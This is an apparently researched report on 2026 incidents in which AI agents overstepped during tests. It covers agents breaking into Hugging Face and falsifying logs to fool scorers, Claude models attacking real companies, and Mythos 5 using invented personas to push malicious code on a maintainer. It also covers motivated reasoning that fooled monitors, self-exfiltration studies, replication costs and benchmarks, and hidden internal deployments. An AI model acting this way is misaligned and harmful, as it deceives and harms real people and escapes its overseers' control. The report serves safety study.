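The most worrying possibility is that the agents had an aim they would pursue whatever their task, such as staying in operation or gaining power. The record contains no clear example of this. The reasons in the table all relate to the test or to other agents taking it. The agents that ended their runs for an experiment were not putting their own survival first. Agents that tried to falsify their records did so to fool the automated scorer, and they seldom wrote about hiding anything from people. After Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents reported that their credentials had stopped working, or waited.

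But two thirds of the agents in the table wanted infrastructure or credentials in general. OpenAI writes that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. The argument about instrumental goals predicts this behavior. Here, the agents wanted the access and information for a test that would end within days.

Some of the behaviour also recurred on unrelated jobs. Agents left notes for one another and tried to get online while filling in spreadsheets in May, and again while taking a hacking test in July. They seem to have used the same method for dealing with obstacles, but there is no sign that they were pursuing the same outcome each time. A method that reappears in every copy of a model can do a great deal of damage, as it did at Hugging Face, but it is easier to change than an aim the agent would defend.

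After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the standing instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. This is further evidence against a deep-seated aim, which should be harder to remove with a few instructions. It is only suggestive, because a model might behave better when it notices that someone is testing it, and the experiments may not have included the main research model.

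The largest gap in the evidence is the week after 13 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. The outside investigators saw no transcripts from that period. OpenAI has described what the agents did there in much more detail than why they did it.

### Where OpenAI and the investigators differ

In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models that were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had broken into Hugging Face to get test answers. In August, OpenAI still gave looking up solutions online as a main reason for the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's August account is somewhat closer to this view, because OpenAI reported that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag.

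The difference matters for predicting what similar agents will do. An agent whose goal is to find an answer has no reason to continue once it has one, but an agent whose goal is to convince an examiner has a reason to interfere with whatever checks its work. Cotra's forecast begins with that incentive to interfere.

OpenAI and the investigators also disagree about whether the agents altered the record. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But the investigators found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them, or about 7%. All of these were small and obvious tests, so they probably didn't distort the findings much. Still, the two statements are hard to reconcile, and anyone planning to supervise agents by reading their logs needs to know which is right.

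OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. OpenAI's summary for the public, released the same day, called it a "warning shot". The second description fits the company's own data better, because serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during a training run that contributed to the main model, well before anyone gave that model ExploitGym. The investigators weren't allowed to assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, but several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

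### What other tests turned up

OpenAI's agents entered four accounts on other services. They used two in the attack and only read data in the other two. OpenAI found a few more cases in other evaluations, but none as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's first announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident. All four happened in hacking tests that were built by the same contractor, Irregular, and accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline and in a simulation.

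- *Claude Opus 4.7* had a fictional company as its target and attacked a real one with the same name, in four separate runs. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data and deleted some records.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into that company's database.
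- *An internal research model* scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

OpenAI's case was the first to become public, but the January case happened six months before the attack on Hugging Face.

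In July, Anthropic wrote that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It revised the second point in a later assessment, which blames two kinds of misalignment that Anthropic calls biased reasoning (interpreting evidence to justify carrying on) and recklessness. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The same caution applies to the reasons OpenAI's agents gave for joining the attack. Anthropic was at least able to rerun its models with altered evidence and see whether they behaved differently.

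Anthropic still finds no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious. This is the company's judgement of its own models, but METR has agreed to investigate independently for at least eight weeks. If Anthropic is right, its models had goals of their own only in the sense that they used unacceptable means to complete a task. They still did real harm, and did so without a message board or other agents to encourage them.

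Much less is known about Meta's case, which the company confirmed to Fortune (2026) in early August. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter to Meta. Meta said in a statement quoted by Shepparton News that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". According to CyberInsider, Irregular, which had also run this test, attributed the incident to the same fault and denied that the model had escaped from a sandbox. Neither company explained in its statement what the model had been trying to do.

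## Whether models know when they overstep

An agent that attacks a real organisation may have mistaken it for part of a test. Anthropic first explained its own incidents this way, since it had told its models that they were offline. The explanation is harder to accept for an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 caused most of the trouble, and both organisations have since tried to work out whether the model knew it was attacking real people.

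### The attack on a software maintainer

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a cyber range, which is a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

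In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used accounts in those people's names to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding assistants to run harmful code. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

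The maintainer refused the code despite pressure from the fake accounts. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI staff noticed on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being careful.

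Some rule-breaking was to be expected, because UK AISI had reported a week earlier that it found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. But AISI had never before seen an agent try to deceive real people outside a test.

### Why AISI doesn't call it an escape

AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems but gave them internet access, because AISI wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with these models. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents explored their surroundings, as agents often do, but none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI. They used access they already had for something nobody had approved, which is enough to make them rogue in the sense used here.

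Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people were lumping this case together with quite different failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored", he said.

Faulty task settings explain part of what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted limits, much like the situation OpenAI's agents had faced. But in other runs, agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also concedes that it never specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit what they did online. It had not thought this necessary for models that had been through alignment training.

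The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also objects to the phrase "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. But that doesn't explain why Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, pointed out that the developers have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to remove this behaviour and still haven't managed it.

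AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events in conditions unlike those the public gets. Safety filters are one difference, though a smaller one for some customers. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the filters it builds into Fable 5, the version for general use.

### Running the attack again

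In August, AISI couldn't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. To find out more, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the incident at the institute and published their results in October as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

During long tasks, when the record of an agent's work grows too long for the model to handle, the model routinely writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words, such as "persona" for the maintainer, and then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real.

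The researchers used each version of the summary in two ways. In one, they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns while another AI system simulated realistic responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. In the other, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

With about four pieces of information added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm real people and was outside the limits of the test. But the extra information made no difference to what it did when it carried on with the task. With all 16 pieces in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.)

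The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's notes. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This is worrying, although an operator would normally put such a rule in the original instructions, where a model might give it more weight than a line in its own notes. Mythos 5 usually obeyed the plain prohibition, but it failed to work out from the facts that it should stop.

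Five of the six other models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

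Models that stopped attacking typically left their earlier action against the maintainer in place. They didn't carry on, but they didn't clean up either.

### Starting an attack and continuing one

In all these runs, the model took over an attack already under way. To see how often models would start an attack themselves, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked at the reasons models gave when they held back.

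| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the limits, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the limits, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the limits, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the limits, or harmful |
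| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the limits, or harmful |

Every model faced the same 100 scenarios, so the set-up alone can't explain the difference between 60% and 0%. But some of the low figures are less reassuring than they look. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack seemed too difficult, which suggests that a more capable model with the same tendencies would go further. Opus 4.8 ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with longer to work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but it might behave differently on the real internet.

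Opus 5 often continued an attack that it found in its notes, but it tried to deliver one in only 1% of the new challenges. The two tests differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, UK AISI had found in April 2026 that most models sometimes continued sabotage already in progress. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, though Opus 4.7 never did. If models tend to treat what is already in their notes as settled, testing only whether they would start an attack will miss some of the danger.

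### Bad arguments for a convenient conclusion

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the person was simulated, and its arguments were poor. One of its most common arguments was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, so an AI must be running it, but many human programmers keep such instructions. It sometimes argued that the exercise must have a solution and that attacking the maintainer was the only one left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. It also treated dates in 2026 as evidence that the whole environment was artificial, although it was 2026.

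Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument and found more of them in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. All of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the conclusion a model needs to finish its task influences how it reads the evidence.

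The arguments all pointed one way, but an honest mistake would have the same effect, because the maintainer was real and any bad arguments would be for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The comparison between models is better evidence. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. As it worked on the task, it also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, without any evidence to justify the change.

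Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as the institute's study. The two teams had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their conclusions aren't fully independent. AISI has also asked METR for a review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of invented people "a severe form of dishonesty".

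Anthropic had found much the same pattern in September, when it examined the separate incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. When Anthropic reran the model with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Several times, it had responded to signs of a real internet by noting that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real.

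Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. So the model could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently when it had a task to finish.

Another Claude model, Opus 4.7, correctly recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The internal research model that stopped when it realised its target was real may have done so by chance, because it kept attacking in most reruns. Mythos 5 could say that an attack was forbidden and harmful without this affecting what it did.

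### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic's newer models also did better in its own tests. In a simulated version of the software-package incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes to training caused the improvement. Biased reasoning had generally decreased from one released model to the next, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a test the company had kept separate. But Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause. Training records contained examples of biased reasoning, but these didn't become more common as training went on.

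Järviniemi and colleagues don't deny that better training helped, but they say they can't separate its effect from that of greater awareness of being tested. This makes AISI's position more cautious than it sounds in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about which of the two was the cause. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Their greater awareness may also be part of the reason Opus 5.5 never attacked.

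A model's awareness that it is in a simulation or test can distort these results in either direction. The model may attack because it has concluded that nobody will get hurt, which would make it look worse than it is, or hold back because it recognises that its alignment is being tested, which would make it look better. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

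Awareness of being tested seems to be growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, a later model. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, internal signs suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic reveals little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

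Without that information, AISI's caution seems right. Anthropic's evidence makes it plausible that training helped, but it would be more convincing if the improvement held in runs where the models showed no sign of suspecting a test. Anthropic doesn't claim to have solved the problem either. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, one of the better-behaved models, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The company attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after the recent incidents.

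### Controlled experiments

Before 2026, researchers had already seen models acknowledge a limit and then cross it. In the best-known tests of 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 goals that conflicted with the direction of the fictional company deploying it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues recall in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) that the model could resort to blackmail and corporate espionage even after explicitly acknowledging that this was unethical. But Anthropic had built those scenarios around a conflict. Tests of whether models would let people shut them down had a related weakness. They gave the models conflicting instructions, which Summerfield and colleagues criticised.

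In October 2026 Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, covering models available up to mid-2025. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the laboratory. The team judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. They think their selection probably favoured studies with striking results, since those attract more attention.

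Strategic deception had the broadest support, although it was often unclear whether the models were deceiving anyone on purpose or imitating a pattern suggested by the prompt. Situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible". The most rigorous study had found evidence against it, and the positive results could have come from memorised facts. A reader in 2025 might reasonably have concluded that models didn't understand their situation well enough to overstep knowingly. That conclusion now looks out of date because newer models can recognise tests, although this is only one part of situational awareness.

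None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues suspect this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous behaviours, because a responsible researcher can't let them happen. AISI's incident provided some of the missing evidence by accident, since it involved a real maintainer and nobody had written a script to tempt the model into deception. Later simulations were less realistic, but they let researchers repeat the attack and change one part of the evidence at a time, so the incident and the simulations are more convincing together.

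Huang and colleagues tested whether separate warning signs can predict more serious failures. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful abilities and evading monitors, and multiplied the three scores. They then ran 400 simulated cases and counted a failure whenever a model achieved a harmful objective without a monitor detecting it. Models with higher combined scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ability alone didn't explain the results, since GPT-5.2 failed much less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro.

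This is useful to developers who want an early warning that takes few resources. But the simulated cases were built around the same traits that made up the score, so some correlation was almost guaranteed. The monitor was also a fairly old model, GPT-4.1, and getting past it doesn't show that a model was trying to evade it.

### What a model's reasons can prove

The reasoning a model writes before it acts can show what information it took into account. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 wrote that a real user was active in the discussion it was about to tamper with, then added that the situation was "presumably staged". The evidence of a real user was therefore in its reasoning, but this doesn't show that it went ahead because it thought the situation was staged.

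Changing the evidence can test whether a model's stated belief explains its behaviour. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it reasonably believed the maintainer was simulated, good evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. The evidence changed the model's answers to direct questions but not its attacks, so the stated belief is a poor explanation of what the model did.

That leaves at least two possibilities. The model may have considered the harm and gone ahead anyway, or a direct question may prompt an assessment that the model doesn't make while working on a task. The second possibility is closer to what Anthropic calls recklessness. It also fits another AISI finding, that depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The experiments can't rule out the first possibility, because a model may not write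 down everything that influences it.

A model's direct answers aren't reliable evidence of its internal state either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The company also found weak signs in the model's internal activity that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state justified.

Models also sometimes claim to be in a simulation when they are doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of the internal use it examined. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

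A false explanation can also mislead a supervisor. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. Anthropic's new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

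## Whether a rogue AI could survive and spread on computer networks

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the ones that tried to deceive a software maintainer ran on computers that their operators could switch off, and eventually did. To survive an attempt by its operator to shut it down, an AI system would have to run on machines that the operator doesn't control or doesn't know about.

### What it would need

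A rogue AI would need a copy of its weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns during training, and computers powerful enough to run them. It would also need money to rent the computers, or stolen access to them. And it would have to avoid being removed by the computers' owners, who might detect it through billing, logs or complaints.

*Autonomous replication* means getting all of this without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a fairly strict standard, requiring the agent to set up a complete working replica on other machines, including the weights, the program around them and the software they run on.

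Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade Research, reports that one of these models, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, takes up about 119 gigabytes. An ordinary laptop could store that. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so an agent running on one of those models would have to steal them.

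An escaped agent could also operate without its own weights. It could pay for access to a hosted model, and *Signals in the Noise* argues that stolen weights are becoming a less central concern for this reason. It could also install an open-weight model and pass on its notes and instructions. OpenAI's agents showed that a project can pass to agents running on a different model. Whether the new agent would count as the same system is partly a matter of definition, but defenders would have to deal with the project either way. However, the hosting company could close the agent's account, and an open-weight model would usually be less capable than the one it replaced.

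### From income to copies

In 2024 METR described a threat it called *rogue replication*, in which agents acquire resources, evade shutdown and make more copies of themselves. If the copies rent their computers, the number that can keep running is their total income divided by the rent for one copy.

According to Air and colleagues, renting the two processors that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs costs $5 to $8 an hour, and renting the one processor that the smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs costs $1 to $2 an hour. Running one copy all year would therefore cost about $44,000 to $70,000 for the larger model and $9,000 to $18,000 for the smaller one. A rogue population earning $1 million a year could keep about 14 to 23 copies of the larger model running, or 57 to 114 of the smaller one. A million copies of the larger model would cost at least $44 billion a year.

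Leading models need more hardware. At the same price per processor, a model that needs 16 of them would cost $350,000 to $560,000 a year, and $1 million would pay for one or two copies. (One copy of the weights can serve several agents at once, so there could be more agents than copies.)

The result depends mostly on whether a copy earns more than its rent. If each copy of the larger model costs $6 an hour and earns $5, every new copy adds to the loss and the population dies out, but if each earns $7, the population can grow until something else stops it.

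There is little evidence that agents can earn that much. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs, which suggests that an agent may struggle to pay for computing power rented by the hour. An agent that stole money or computing power might do better, and OpenAI's agents did get into other people's accounts.

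The calculation also assumes that income grows in proportion to the number of copies, but thousands of copies running the same fraud would compete for the same victims and attract more attention from the police. Cloud companies would also have to keep renting them computers, although a few might do so without many checks.

A more capable model is more likely to earn enough to pay for its computing power, but it is usually larger and so costs more to run. A comment on *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a speculative scenario, suggests that a model of roughly human ability would be so large that no more than a few million rogue copies could run. Even that estimate may be too high, because three million copies would cost at least $130 billion a year at the two-processor price, unless most of the computing power was stolen.

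### Testing the steps separately

In 2025, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a test of the abilities an agent would need to replicate. It has 20 groups of tasks covering four areas: obtaining resources such as money and computers, getting a model's weights, setting the model up on new computers, and keeping it running there. Some tasks require the agent to pass the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers, or to buy computing power from a cloud company.

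Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. This scoring is generous, because a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks scores on 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The models were best at getting money and computers, but struggled to copy a model on to new machines and keep it there.

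These scores overstate how close the models were to surviving on their own. The tasks were simplified and separate, but a real system would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four steps had an independent 60% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed about 13% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute itself thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions.

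### Copying a model from machine to machine

In a May 2026 test, Air and colleagues told each AI agent to break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B because they had no access to their own weights.

| Model | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
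|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Excluding refusals gives a better measure of ability. Refusals matter too, since GPT-5.4 refused the task more than half the time. But they offer little protection with open-weight models, which anyone can train to stop refusing.

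When the older Claude models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, agreed to try, they took full control of the server every time but then usually couldn't get the copy working. Most of the improvement in Opus 4.6 was therefore in moving a large model and setting it up.

The researchers also tried a chain of machines. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one set of instructions on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy attacked a machine in Finland, and another copy spread from there to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it. This was a single demonstration. In repeated tests of later links, the larger Qwen model succeeded 9% of the time on the second link and 6% on the third.

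For a population of copies to grow, each copy has to produce more than one successor, on average, before somebody removes it. That would take at least four attempts per copy at a 33% success rate, and at least 17 at a 6% success rate. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, so an agent would probably have time for hundreds of attempts.

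A rogue AI might not have hundreds of targets. The test servers had one planted weakness each and none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the agents where to find them. The servers also had the powerful processors needed to run the copied model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

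This obstacle could shrink as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 in the test and is small enough to run on the best home computers. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are older than most of the models in that summer's incidents, so the results probably understate what agents could do to the same servers by late 2026.

### Whether an agent would try

The agents in these tests were following instructions. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by December 2025, and Air and colleagues think current systems may have no lasting motivation to do it.

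Models have tried to copy themselves in more contrived situations. In one earlier study that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they controlled a group of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, it copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

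*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps shrinking the services an agent has set up. An agent told to keep those services available could have a reason to copy itself elsewhere, even if it placed no value on its own survival. This is a small-scale example of the argument that survival can become an instrumental goal, and replication probably is more realistic as a result of such a task than of a model valuing survival for its own sake.

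Anthropic and OpenAI have nonetheless reduced the role of replication in their safety policies. Anthropic once included it in the thresholds that would trigger stronger safeguards, but reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI now treats replication as a research topic, so it no longer holds up model releases.

### Staying inside an AI company

A *rogue deployment* can also exist inside the developer's own systems. Most of what an agent needs is already available there, so it may have little reason to leave.

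| Requirement | Across the internet | Inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The agent has to steal them or use an open-weight model | The company's computers are already running them |
| Computers | It has to find suitable machines and rent them or break in | It can use whatever the employee running it can use |
| Money | It has to earn or steal enough to pay the rent | The company pays |
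| Avoiding removal | Many owners each see a small part of the activity | One owner has the bills and logs, and can switch everything off |

METR examined this possibility in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents at these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months.

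An agent that is short of computing power could start an unauthorised copy of itself just to finish a task. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours reports that Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular model for a task but found that the account had run out of credit, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that instead.

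METR's David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a malicious Claude to test whether an AI agent could operate there undetected. He found that an agent with an employee's normal permissions could start unmonitored work with enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. Taking the model's weights out of the company would be harder, because both Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to them.

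Rein estimated that if a Claude kept taking rogue actions, Anthropic would catch it within a few days, or at most weeks. Anthropic's monitoring could easily miss any one action, but the agent would have to take a great many to achieve much. It might plant a weakness that made later sabotage easier, but after catching it, staff would probably find and undo most of the damage.

The agents' poor judgement was a large part of the protection against hidden deployments. Rein wrote 16 good plans and 16 bad ones for getting round Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than guessing at telling them apart. As 80,000 Hours explains, agents do well when they can make many small attempts and quickly learn which ones worked. A hidden deployment gives them little chance to practise, because one mistake can expose it. But companies are working hard to improve their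 models' strategic judgement for commercial reasons, so this protection may not last.

The estimate of days or weeks is one person's judgement about one company. It also assumes that the company investigates, whereas OpenAI let its agents keep working after the first warnings. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so this was not a clear case of a rogue deployment. The incident supported METR's view that a determined company can shut agents down, but it also showed that a company may take weeks to act with that determination. Cotra, who led the METR report with Wijk, later forecast that agents would probably be able to establish a hidden deployment by about the end of February 2027.

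### Removing a rogue AI that has already spread

If copies of a rogue AI spread around the world, governments would have few good ways to remove them all. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers three drastic options: releasing specialised AI to fight them, shutting down the internet, and setting off nuclear weapons in space to disable electronics.

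Vermeer deliberately starts from an extreme case. The rogue AI has spread or soon will, threatens a catastrophe, and can keep working without people to maintain it, which would mean doing without the staff of power stations and chip factories. In this scenario, the United States has to act quickly and alone. The paper leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

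**Specialised AI.** One type, which RAND's Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and waste their processing power so that the rogue AI couldn't use it. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Specialised AI is the only one of the three options aimed at removing the rogue AI while leaving most of the infrastructure intact.

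Using specialised AI against a rogue AI could also leave people with two AI systems out of control. A hunter that needed permission for every move might be too slow to win, so people might have to give it enough independence that they could lose control of it. The vermin could have a built-in off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Defenders would have one advantage, since they could run a hunter on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find computers wherever it could. Nobody has built either version, and Vermeer calls the approach highly speculative but thinks it is more likely to work than the other options.

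Shutting down the internet would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself and for its copies to work together. It wouldn't delete the copies already running, and people would have to hunt for those without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, public safety, military operations and the control systems of essential services, causing enormous economic harm.

The main obstacle is that the internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers three places to intervene:

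- *Routing.* The large networks that carry traffic between countries could stop announcing routes to one another. But most of these networks are probably based outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act at once.
- *Names.* Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. This makes the system easier to shut down. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
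- *Physical connections.* There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel through private links and satellites.

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. The pulse might destroy the computers running the rogue AI or cut off their electricity.

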